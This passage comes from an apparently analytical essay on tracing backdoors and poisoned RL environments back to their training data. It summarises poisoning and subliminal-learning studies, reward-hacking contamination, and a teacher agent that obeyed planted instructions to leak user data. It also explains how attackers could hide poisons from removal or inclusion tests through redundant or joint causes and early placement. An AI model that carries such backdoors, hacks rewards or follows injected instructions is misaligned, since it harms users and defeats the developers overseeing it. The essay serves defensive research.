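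The long view seems fairly easy to estimate if the later rollouts stay fixed. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, the workshop paper that preceded this work, reported a strong correlation between estimated and actual effects under replay. Liu and colleagues also found that their estimates tracked replay retraining closely over one to five rounds, with agreement declining slowly. The one-round score matched replay retraining well over one round but not over longer periods.

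### Checking the estimates against retraining

In the more important test, the policy generates new data. Liu and colleagues trained two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, for two consecutive rounds. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, and for each one they removed the subset and retrained 32 times with fresh rollouts. They then computed the rank correlation between the average measured effect of each removal and the sum of the removed records' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean that the scores did not help predict the order.

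For FrozenLake, they removed single records instead, used 256 retraining runs, and reported the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for the robots.

| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 | not reported |
| One-round | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| Optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| Optimization and sampling effects | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

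On both robots, adding the sampling effect made practically no difference to how well the scores correlated with the truth. This does not prove that the two sets of scores agree, since two rankings can match the truth equally well and still differ from each other. But Liu and colleagues also measured quantities that govern the size of the sampling effect, and these suggest it was tiny on both robots.

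This result favors the view that definitions matter little, but the test left very little room for the sampling effect to appear. With two rounds, only records from the first round can influence later rollouts, and only once. The estimate of the sampling effect is also incomplete, because Liu and colleagues used only the probability of the action in a given situation for P(x). They did not account for a changed policy also getting into different situations, which could be a large part of the effect for a robot.

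The correlations are weak. A rank correlation of 0.2 means that the scores account for about 4% of the variation in the subsets' ranks. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise in the retraining results, a problem Mlodozeniec and colleagues also had with single deletions in supervised learning. But we can't rule out that some of it comes from sampling effects that the estimate misses.

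Random subsets are also a hard case because each contains a similar mixture of helpful and harmful records, which leaves little difference between them to predict. The records from a poisoned environment would push the model in a common direction, so their combined effect should stand out more. A method that ranks random subsets poorly might still rank environments well, although this experiment did not test that.

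In FrozenLake, however, the estimate with the sampling effect did best, and the one without it did slightly worse than the simple one-round score. The difference between the two estimates is 0.226, and their standard errors are 0.041 with the sampling effect and 0.161 without it. If the two errors are independent, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the evidence is not strong. But it is a reason not to assume that the effect is always negligible, even over two rounds.

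Liu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the learning rate and the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes as the weights move). FrozenLake's learning rate was 50 times that of the two robots, and its curvature was much lower. A ratio they use to gauge the sampling effect was about 0.009 for FrozenLake, 0.00002 for HalfCheetah and 0.0000005 for Ant.

Their list of training settings suggests another possible reason. The standard settings include a penalty for moving away from the policy that collected the data, with a strength of 5 for Ant, 1 for HalfCheetah and 0 for FrozenLake. This penalty should also limit how much one record can change later rollouts. RL on language models often uses a very weak penalty or none at all, as in FrozenLake, but it also uses much lower learning rates, which should reduce the sampling effect. It isn't obvious whether the weaker penalty or the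 lower learning rates matter more.

### From two rounds to a hundred

A sampling effect too small to notice over two rounds can build up. Suppose it increases Δ by 1% in every later round and nothing else changes Δ. After one later round, the two definitions differ by 1%. After 100, Δ has grown by a factor of 1.01^100, or about 2.7, so the difference is about 170%. But if the increase in each round is 1% divided by the number of rounds since the event, the difference after 100 rounds is only about 5%.

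The theorem of Liu and colleagues covers the favorable case, because it assumes a learning rate that shrinks in just this way. After 100 later rounds, its bound on the relative gap, e^α H^α − 1 with H = 100, depends heavily on α:

- If α is 0.05, it is 1.051 × 1.259 − 1, or about 0.32. The sampling effect then adds at most about a third.
- If α is 0.5, it is 1.649 × 10 − 1, or about 15.5. A bound that allows the sampling effect to be 15 times the optimization effect tells us almost nothing.

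The bound passes 1 when α is about 0.12. Beyond that point, it no longer guarantees that the optimization effect is the larger of the two.

Even a bound of 0.32 is less reassuring than it seems, because it compares the sampling effect with an upper limit on the optimization effect, not with the particular record's own optimization effect. A record with an optimization effect close to zero could still have a much larger sampling effect. This happened in Rege's bandit example, where the replay effect was tiny and the correction for future data determined the answer.

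The theorem also doesn't explain the result on Ant. It requires the product of the learning rate, the number of updates per round, and the curvature to be below 1 in the first later round. Ant's learning rate was 0.0001, its measured curvature was about 2,400, and its standard settings call for at least 20 updates per round, so the product is at least 4.8. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while the standard settings for both robots use the optimizer Adam. The agreement on the robots is therefore an experimental finding about two rounds, and we can't use the theorem to extend it to a hundred rounds.

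Liu and colleagues' data-filtering method ignores sampling effects and looks at most five rounds ahead. On the standard control tasks, it reduced the number of rollouts needed to match ordinary training by 42.8% on average. Looking more than about five rounds ahead brought no added benefit on the two robots, so a short horizon is sensible for filtering. A developer tracing a behavior through a whole training run cannot choose the horizon this way.

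### Language models

Liu and colleagues also applied their filter when training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, and it made training more than three times as fast. But they used only the optimization effect, over windows of two rounds, so the experiment does not show how large the sampling effect is in a language model.

Fresh rollouts are expensive, which makes it tempting to reuse old ones. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, measured the cost for a model with 1.5 billion parameters: generating a batch of rollouts took 320 seconds, while computing gradients and updating on a batch took 36. Their method scores prompts instead of individual rollouts. Before training, the starting model answers every prompt several times. Later, the method reuses those answers to estimate each prompt's gradient for the current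 model, weighting every token by

(current model's probability of the token) / (starting model's probability of it)

A prompt's score is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient on a small set of validation problems. For their main models, the developers recalculate the scores every 200 steps and continue training on the top 10% of prompts. Training the smaller of these models to a given accuracy took 2.66 times as many steps on the full dataset as on the selected prompts, and about 2.2 times as long. Training on a random 10% of the prompts did worse than training on all of them.

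The method assumes that the current model is still close to the starting model. Zhu and colleagues note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, usually stays below 0.1 in this kind of training. To check the approximation, they compared the gradients from old and new rollouts on 50 problems, using a model 200 steps into training. The cosine similarity exceeded 0.6 for 40 of the 50. But when they used each set of gradients to find the problems most similar to a given one, the top 10% agreed only 28.8% of the time. Old rollouts can give roughly the right gradient direction but quite a different ranking of problems, and an investigator needs the ranking to find a culprit.

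Zhu and colleagues also limited the check to problems that both versions of the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left out the hardest cases. If the starting model always fails a problem, the old rollouts on it all have an advantage of zero, so the method estimates that the problem has no influence. The method could easily miss a behavior that training teaches almost from scratch for the same reason. If the starting model shows the behavior in one rollout in 1,000, a group of eight will contain it less than 1% of the time. If an earlier environment then makes the behavior common, the old rollouts will not reflect the change, and the method will miss the kind of indirect influence on which replay and recollection differ.

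Nautiyal's experiment with a planted nonsense word covers many more rounds, with 1,000 steps of GRPO. Nautiyal tested whether gradient scores could find the responsible rollouts, but did not compare replay with recollection. In the main runs, the training program gave extra reward for the word only during the first 200 steps, so the responsible rollouts were known and made up about 9% of the total.

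Three gradient methods each picked as many rollouts as the responsible set contained, and 38 to 42% of their picks were correct, compared with 9%. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without any reference to the planted word, did about as well, at 39 to 42%. The extra reward had created score differences within groups, and GRPO only learns from groups with such differences, so the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something. Among the early steps that did produce an update, they did no better than chance.

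A baseline modeled on the one-round approach of Hu and colleagues scored exactly zero because it used rollouts from late in training, while the cause lay in the first fifth of the run. An attacker could defeat such a method just by placing the poisoned tasks early, without knowing anything about replay or recollection.

Nautiyal also scored individual rollouts, newly sampled from a saved version of each model, and controlled for the probability the model assigned to its own text. The only gradient method tested this way distinguished rollouts with the planted word from those without it in two of the three models. But in another new sample of rollouts from one of those two, the result was no longer distinguishable from chance. The gradients of the planted word's tokens gave a more consistent signal in all three models. This may help detect a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, but is less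 promising for one that produces, say, subtly insecure code.

In the closely matched earlier runs, removing the responsible rollouts and retraining weakened the behavior with every seed. A removal test could therefore detect a cause that the gradient scores could not.

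## Experiments with planted poisons: how large and direct the effects are

Removal tests should work best when someone has deliberately planted a strong cause, so experiments with planted poisons are the best evidence for the view that the choice of definition hardly matters. The most informative of these experiments is by Guo and colleagues, who in effect ran both a removal test and an inclusion test.

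### One poison under two tests

Guo and colleagues used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In separate experiments, they added 200 poisoned tasks to each of three datasets: about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming problems. The backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests when the trigger is present and keep refusing them otherwise. The success rate is the share of harmful requests with the trigger that get at least one harmful answer in eight attempts.

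For Qwen2.5-3B and the mathematics problems, this rate was 12.1% before training, 13.5% after the clean tasks, 73.5% after the poisoned tasks and 74.4% after both. Removing the poison from the mixed run lowers the rate by 74.4 − 13.5 = 60.9 points. Adding the poison to the starting model raises it by 73.5 − 12.1 = 61.4 points.

| Model and clean tasks | Before training | Clean only | Poison only | Both | Removal effect | Inclusion effect |
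|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 12.1% | 13.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 60.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 13.9% | 15.6% | 66.5% | 67.1% | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 10.1% | 11.2% | 60.5% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 50.4 |
| Mistral-7B, science | 24.6% | 25.8% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 41.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama3-8B, programming | 9.0% | 11.4% | 76.9% | 76.3% | 64.9 | 67.9 |

None of the 15 combinations of model and task type departs from the pattern. The smallest effect is Mistral's in science, and the widest gap between the two tests is 3.0 points, for Llama 3 in programming. On average, the removal effect is 53.7 points and the inclusion effect 53.5. (The paper's abstract gives an average loss of safety of 73%, which doesn't match these figures.)

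Checking whether any of eight answers is harmful makes the backdoor look stronger than checking a single answer would. A rate of 74.4% over eight attempts is possible even if only 16% of individual answers are harmful. An investigator who sampled one answer per request might see a much smaller difference between the models.

### What the agreement does and doesn't prove

The two tests were bound to agree about the culprit, because there were only two suspects. Write f(P) for the success rate after training on the poison, f(C) for the rate after the clean tasks, f(P,C) for the rate after both, and f(0) for the rate before training. The poison's lead over the clean tasks is then

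removal: [f(P,C) − f(C)] − [f(P,C) − f(P)] = f(P) − f(C)

inclusion: [f(P) − f(0)] − [f(C) − f(0)] = f(P) − f(C)

The lead is the same in both tests, however strongly the two sets of tasks interact. With three or more environments, the lead can differ between the tests, and the tests can rank the environments differently.

The sizes of the effects are more informative, because nothing forced them to agree. The removal effect minus the inclusion effect equals

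f(P,C) − f(P) − f(C) + f(0)

which is zero if the effects of the two sources simply add up. In the 15 combinations it lies between −3.0 and +2.7 points, so the poison did about as much on its own as it did in company.

This suggests that the poison worked directly. A model that trains only on poisoned tasks has no other tasks through which the poison could act. If the poison had also acted indirectly through the clean tasks, its total effect should usually have been larger in the mixed run. Clean training might have weakened the direct effect by just as much as an indirect effect added, but that is unlikely to happen 15 times.

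As training went on, harmful answers became steadily more common and the spread of rewards within the poisoned tasks shrank, as one would expect if the model was learning from those tasks themselves.

Guo and colleagues did not run a replay, but the poison leads by at least 41 points in every combination. By the condition derived earlier, replay could rank the clean tasks first only if its scores differed from the removal scores by more than 20 points. That seems unlikely, because the clean tasks did not contain the trigger and the models behaved normally without it.

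A replay would train a new model on text from the poisoned one, and that text could pass on the poisoned behavior. In "subliminal learning", a model picks up a trait from text written by a model that has the trait, even if the text has nothing to do with it. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Insider Training*, used this method to make a model favor turkeys or the United Kingdom, after filtering out every explicit reference to them. But at least 75% of the training examples had to come from the biased source, and the trait was a simple preference, not a backdoor. In a replay, nearly all the text could come from a poisoned model, so this effect is worth testing for.

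The small gaps also imply that training varied little from run to run. Each gap combines the results of three training runs, and the typical gap is about 1.5 points. Even if that gap is entirely due to chance, a single run would vary by only about 0.9 points. The rates varied far more between Nautiyal's three seeds. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues tested hundreds of requests, while Nautiyal used 20 test prompts. Guo and colleagues had also screened their tasks beforehand for how well they could teach the backdoor. Without part of that screening, the success rate on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%, so the large, steady effects come from a well-made poison, and other faulty tasks may not produce them.

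### When the attacker controls the scoring

The evidence is less tidy when the attacker also changes the scoring, which Guo and colleagues left intact.

Draganov and colleagues used GRPO to train a 12-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers. A second grader secretly added reward for praising a target, which was again either turkeys or the United Kingdom. A quarter of the 500 prompts encouraged the model to mention the target. When asked to choose between the target and an alternative, the trained model picked the target more than 40% of the time, up from about 20%.

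Draganov and colleagues then tried to weaken the attack by filtering the prompts before training. For the United Kingdom, one filter dropped 10% of the prompts at random, and another used a language model to look for suspicious ones. Both happened to remove 7% of the poisoned prompts, yet the model trained after random filtering chose the United Kingdom 31% of the time, compared with 14% for the other model. The filters differed somewhat in how many clean prompts they removed, but much of the 17-point difference is probably chance. Draganov and colleagues could not rule out that some attacks had failed because of randomness in RL.

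When random differences between runs are nearly as large as the effect, an investigator who compares one run with the suspect environment and one without it could easily clear a guilty vendor. These filters also left the poisoned grader in place, so removing the whole environment should have a larger effect.

### Poison that enters through the environment

Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls only a tool or web page. A capable "teacher" agent collected examples for training a smaller "student" model, and the attacker planted instructions to leak user information in a tool or page the teacher used. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and the student later learned from the resulting examples.

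In a customer-service test, 200 of about 4,000 training examples contained the malicious action. After fine-tuning, the student leaked information in 100% of test tasks that contained the planted instructions, compared with 17% before. In a web-browsing test, 1,242 of about 54,000 examples were bad, and the rate rose from 41% to about 92%. These increases of 83 and 51 points are as large as those in Guo and colleagues' study, but the comparison is weaker because the 17% and 41% baselines come from a student with no fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning could make an agent more obedient in general, which might explain some of the increase.

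This experiment can't show how far replay and re-collection diverge, because the teacher's weights never changed and the student only copied the teacher's examples, generating no training data of its own. A compromised page affected only the examples that the teacher collected while using it. If the developer removed the page and collected all the examples again, the others would be much the same.

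Smaller RL agents do learn from their own experience, and attackers have poisoned them through their environments. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack through a third-party agent that the victim trains alongside. The attack reached a peak success rate of over 90% by corrupting 3% of the data. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a malicious simulator that plants a backdoor without changing or observing the rewards, so a developer who audited only the scoring code would find nothing wrong. Both papers measure how well the attack works, but neither measures whether anyone can trace it.

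### How much poison it takes

A small share of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

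Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how well the attack worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference. In RL, Guo and colleagues found that their 200 poisoned tasks worked about equally well at every training set size they tried. This is further evidence of a direct effect, since a poison that worked mainly through the clean data should depend on the amount of clean data. It also means that a vendor shouldn't be ruled out as a suspect just because it supplied a small share of the tasks.

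A backdoor's success rate can vary with model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to train the models as command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path contained a certain company's name. Agents did so at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Agents trained without the poison never did, so a removal test would attribute the entire rate to the poison.

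A rare string of characters made a much weaker trigger. In single runs of the largest model, the rate was 20% with 0.1% poison and 1.4% when the poison was cut to 2,500 documents, which is still ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. Larger models were more vulnerable at the same dose in all the experiments, so weak results in small models shouldn't reassure developers of frontier models much.

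An inclusion test run immediately after training on the poisoned text would probably have missed the backdoor. It hardly showed after this first stage, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents give commands. It appeared only after supervised fine-tuning on clean examples, at 92.0%, and stayed at about that level through the later stages, including GRPO.

Sharp thresholds create a similar problem. When Boisvert and colleagues put poisoned examples directly into the customer-service training set, 40 examples had no effect and 80 produced the malicious action only 1% of the time, but 100 produced it 97% of the time. If an environment is only just above the threshold, it could look harmless to an investigator who saves money by running an inclusion test on four fifths of its tasks.

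### When nobody has seen the trigger

In all the backdoor experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could measure the behavior whenever they liked. A developer may never see it.

Guo and colleagues also gave the models ordinary safety tests without the trigger. In all 15 combinations, the models trained on a mixture of poisoned and clean tasks scored within 0.6 points of those trained on clean tasks alone. A developer who removed the poison and retrained, but measured only behavior without the trigger, would conclude that the poisoned tasks had done nothing. Ordinary tests of ability didn't reveal the poisoning either, since the mixed models did about as well as the clean ones in mathematics, science and programming.

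The poisoned agents trained by Hu, Hu and colleagues also never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger. A trigger such as a file path containing a company's name can occur in ordinary work on that company's machines, so the attacker doesn't have to plant it there. The developer's tests may never include such a path.

It may be possible to get the trigger from the model itself. The models in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) could not at first name a phrase that set off their own backdoors. After RL training that rewarded them for suggesting phrases that worked, models with five different kinds of backdoor reached average rewards of 0.7 to 0.9. A model with a backdoor for writing vulnerable code often suggested phrases that were not the planted trigger but still produced vulnerable code. An approximate trigger would be enough for a removal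 test, which only needs some way to bring out the behavior. But the training has to reward the right behavior, so someone must already have a fair idea of what the backdoor does.

### Finding one poisoned environment among many

The most direct test would be to hide a poisoned environment among several others in an RL run on a language model and then try to trace it, but nobody appears to have published one. Guo and colleagues mixed their poison with one kind of clean task at a time, so they never had to identify it among several candidates.

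Nautiyal's study of a planted nonsense word comes closest, but even there the RL rollouts were not the only cause. The model had first learned the word from ten supervised examples, so that the planned reward would have something to reinforce. With one seed, removing all the responsible rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of planted answers by 35 points, to about 65% of test prompts, and this drop measured only what RL had added to the supervised training.

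Nautiyal also points out that a simple search for the planted word, combined with the reward each rollout received, nearly reproduces the list of responsible rollouts. If a behavior is this easy to search for, an investigator may not need attribution. But a backdoor can spread well beyond what the poisoned tasks contain. Guo and colleagues' poison taught a 3-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests, and the trigger also worked on tests of harmful agent actions and malicious code, where the success rate rose from 22% to 82%. An investigator who noticed the malicious code first and searched the training data for similar code might miss the poison. A removal test doesn't depend on the poison resembling the behavior.

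Deng and colleagues showed that tracing can work for accidental faults. Before training, they predicted which prompts would contribute most to reward hacking, and acting on those predictions delayed the hacking in new RL runs. Their study had no attacker, so nobody had tried to make the harmful prompts hard to find.

Retraining for every suspect takes too much compute, as the earlier estimates showed, so investigators will want a lighter method to shorten the list. That method may not find the same culprit, even where removal tests succeed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compares methods for finding poisoned examples that made up 5% of a supervised training set. Gradient-based methods consistently did badly because the poisoned examples looked so much like the clean ones. A method that uses the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples almost perfectly. Investigators using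 these two kinds of tools could disagree completely about a backdoor that a removal test would detect easily.

The people who made these poisons also wanted them to work, and had no reason to hide the source of the effect. An attacker who expects an inclusion test might prefer a poison that does nothing alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, for example, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) could turn their poisoned examples into a reliable backdoor only by mixing them with clean ones. Later RL can also activate a poison that had little effect by itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed reward hacking, and the models still almost never hacked. RL with a flawed scoring rule then raised the rate to over 96% in two of them, although the same kind of RL had not taught those two models to hack without the contaminated examples.

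## Redundant and joint causes: when testing one environment at a time misleads

A removal test and an inclusion test can give opposite answers even when both are well defined. Each changes one environment at a time, so they agree only if that environment has about the same effect alongside the others as it does alone. The tests nearly agreed on Guo and colleagues' poisons, differing by at most 3 points. But an attacker who controls two environments can make the difference as large as the whole effect.

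Suppose that poisoned environments A and B teach the same backdoor, and that training on either or both brings its success rate to 72%. A and B are then redundant causes. Removing just one changes nothing, because the other still teaches the backdoor. An investigator who relied on removal tests would clear both vendors, although an inclusion test would attribute the full 72 points to each environment.

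Now suppose the backdoor needs both environments, making A and B joint causes. Training on either one alone has no effect, and training on both gives a rate of 72%. The inclusion test therefore gives each a score of 0, but removing either one lowers the rate by 72 points.

The removal effect minus the inclusion effect is −72 points for the redundant pair and +72 for the joint pair. Neither seeds nor replay causes this disagreement, because every run here generates its own rollouts and we can average over as many seeds as we like.

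### Two arsonists in one forest

Philosophers call this kind of redundancy overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. In one version, either match alone would burn down the whole forest, and in the other, it takes both. On the simplest counterfactual view, an event is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. This view gives a sensible answer when both matches are needed, but when either is enough, it implies that neither arsonist caused the fire.

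The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory, thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgments about them (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). A developer can't dismiss them as easily, because an attacker can create one on purpose.

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to change other facts as well. Roughly, a match counts as a cause if the fire would have depended on it in some other situation, such as one where the second arsonist stayed at home. Further conditions rule out situations that interfere with the process that actually led to the fire. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) compares several versions of the definition, and all of them count each match as a cause when the fire needs both. A developer can do the equivalent by leaving out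 B and then checking whether also leaving out A makes a difference.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, quantify this idea as a cause's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Two redundant poisons have a degree of 1/2 each, and two joint poisons have a degree of 1 each. In an investigation, k is the smallest number of other environments the developer must remove before removing this one changes the outcome.

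The order of training can hide which of two redundant poisons taught the model a behavior. Suppose the run reaches A first, and A teaches the behavior so thoroughly that all eight rollouts in each of B's groups show it. Those rollouts all get the same score, so B teaches the model nothing. This resembles another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, in which the first of two fires to reach a house burns it down, although the second would have done so anyway. If the developer removes A and recollects rollouts, B's groups again contain both successes and failures, provided the model sometimes shows the behavior on its own, and B teaches it instead. If the developer removes A and replays the recorded rollouts, B's scores are still equal, so the model doesn't learn the behavior. Replay therefore identifies A and recollection identifies neither environment, but the developer needs to drop both.

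### Clean data that activate a poison

Joint causation doesn't require a second attacker. In the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, the other cause was ordinary clean data.

They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German words. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name.

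They then fine-tuned the original model on the poisoned lists alone and asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and still never for anyone else. The extra training steps don't explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps gave 0%. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists gave at most 4%.

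These poisoned lists rely on subliminal learning, but other poisons also became stronger when Clarke and colleagues added clean data. In one experiment, 600 poisoned examples answered Michael's requests for a bird species with outdated names from an 1838 book. A model trained on these alone answered general questions from Michael in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got current names raised this to 71.9%. The true rate is probably lower, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers it had counted as 19th-century in style in related runs, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona.

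The reward-hacking experiment is more relevant to RL developers, though its effect was smaller. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming a stated grading criterion, under a system prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. After training on 970 of these, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When Clarke and colleagues replaced 80% of the examples with ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%, even though only 194 poisoned examples remained. These rates come from the worst point in each run, which inflates them slightly.

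### Why contrast helps the poison

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. Two features, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael, could account for the German influence. They occur together in every poisoned example, so the poisoned data cannot show which one matters. Training also favors small changes to the model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task is a much stronger feature than the name. The test questions don't involve number lists, so they don't trigger this link.

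The clean examples contain the same task without the German influence, so linking that influence to the task fits them poorly. The remaining possibility is to link it to the name.

Let x be the share of the trait that the model attributes to the task, and y the share it attributes to the trigger. On average, the fit minimizes

n_p(1 − x − y)² + q n_c x² + a x² + c y²

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the penalties for changing the model, with a much smaller than c. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

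y = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give y = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises y to 0.76, but adding unrelated data, for which q = 0, leaves it at 0.03. Likewise, when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instruction data in their experiments, the rate of German answers stayed at 0%.

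The model also wrongly predicts that no amount of poison can work by itself. After training on 200,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller language model, answered Michael in German every time. An inclusion test with enough data might detect such a poison. Longer training alone might not, since Gemma still showed no effect after 50 passes over 15,000 lists.

### What would have to hold in RL

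All these models learned by supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples. Clarke and colleagues used RL only to build one of the models that wrote poisoned data. For a poisoned RL environment to work the same way, its tasks would need a trigger, and there would have to be similar honest tasks without it. An attacker could arrange both by copying the format of a popular public environment and adding a trigger.

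The number of poisoned lists also matters. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect and 500 gave a rate of 18%. The threshold seemed to be roughly one poisoned example per training batch. The German backdoor also required an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, such as AdamW, and never appeared with plain gradient descent. Developers commonly use AdamW for RL on language models, so this condition is easy to meet.

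The contrast may be harder to get in RL. In supervised training, every clean example pushes the model toward an ordinary answer. With GRPO, an honest task pushes against a behavior only if some rollouts in a group show it and score worse than the others. Honest tasks may therefore provide little contrast if the behavior never appears in them or doesn't affect the score. The number lists also came from a separate model that already had the trait, whereas in RL the model learns from its own text. An attacker would more plausibly use something like the reward-hacking examples, where the unwanted behavior is visible and a verifier can reward it.

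RL can be one part of a joint cause, as it was for the two models in *Countdown-Code* that hacked regularly only after both contaminated examples and flawed RL. But RL rewarded the bad behavior directly in that case, while Clarke and colleagues' clean data never contained that behavior.

### Dividing the credit

In the German experiment, the success rate is 0% with the clean lists alone, 0% with the poisoned lists alone and 72% with both. An inclusion test therefore assigns the poison no credit. A removal test assigns 72 points each to the poison and the clean data, for a total of twice the actual effect.

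The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each source a share of the rise in the rate so that the shares add up to the total. A source's share is the average rise when it is added to the training data, taken over every order in which the sources could be added one at a time. Here the sources are the poison and the clean lists, so there are two orders. In both, the first source added has no effect and the second raises the rate by 72 points, so each source gets 36 points.

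The table compares these joint causes with two redundant poisons that each give 72% on their own.

| Two sources | Inclusion test | Removal test | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causes | 0 each | 72 each | 36 each | 1 each |
| Redundant causes | 72 each | 0 each | 36 each | 1/2 each |

Although the Shapley values are the same in both rows, removing one of two joint causes eliminates the backdoor, while removing one of two redundant causes leaves it in place. Shapley values can therefore help rank suspect environments, but the developer can't tell from them how many to remove.

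They also depend on how we divide the data. Suppose ten honest vendors each supply enough clean lists to activate the poison. The poison then gets all the credit unless it comes first in the order, which happens one time in 11. Its Shapley value is 72 × 10/11, or about 65 points, and each honest vendor's is about 0.7. A removal test gives the poison 72 points and each honest vendor 0, because the other nine can still activate the poison. An honest vendor is most likely to be falsely accused when it is the only supplier of a certain kind of task.

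Computing exact Shapley values requires a training run for every combination of sources, which means 1,024 runs for ten sources. This is infeasible for 1,000 environments, and even estimates from randomly chosen orderings of the environments need many runs.

### A cause that is not an attack

The clean lists were as necessary for the backdoor as the poisoned ones, but they weren't an attack. Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew. They define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations it considered possible before acting. A doctor whose prescription kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death, but not to blame if they didn't know about the side effect. A court might still ask what the doctor should have known.

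Suppose an honest vendor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its lists will help activate someone else's backdoor. If the lists do help, the vendor's degree of responsibility is 1 but its degree of blame is 0.001. An attacker who is 90% sure that the developer will mix in suitable clean data has a degree of blame of 0.9. The measure of blame leaves out intention by design, so a vendor that should have noticed an intruder in its systems could also score high without wanting to harm anyone.

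People often single out the abnormal cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of flowers that die because nobody watered them. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but most people blame the gardener, whose job it was. An investigator could similarly treat the clean data as normal and the poisoned data as the abnormal cause, but would first have to know which data are clean, and a reader could not tell the poisoned number lists from the others.

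It could help to replace a vendor's tasks with similar ones from another source instead of just removing them. The backdoor should survive if the vendor supplied only contrast, since the substitutes should supply that too, and disappear if the vendor supplied the poison. Clarke and colleagues tried such a replacement with Gemma, using lists of random numbers instead of the clean lists. The peak rate of German answers fell from around 90% to around 40%, so the substitutes worked, though less well. With Qwen3-8B, the substitutes produced no consistent rise, and an investigator who relied on them would have wrongly suspected the clean data. Substitutes therefore need to match the original tasks closely.

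### Searching 1,000 environments

Testing 1,000 environments separately takes 1,000 runs. Programmers face a similar problem when a new version of a program fails and any of thousands of changes could be the cause. Zeller's *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?* presents an algorithm that found one faulty change among 178,000 changed lines of code within a few hours.

The simplest way to search is by halving. The developer trains on everything except 500 of the environments. If the behavior disappears, the poison is among those 500; otherwise it is among the others. The developer then restores everything, leaves out half of the remaining suspects, and trains again. Ten runs are enough to find a single poisoned environment among as many as 1,024, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1.

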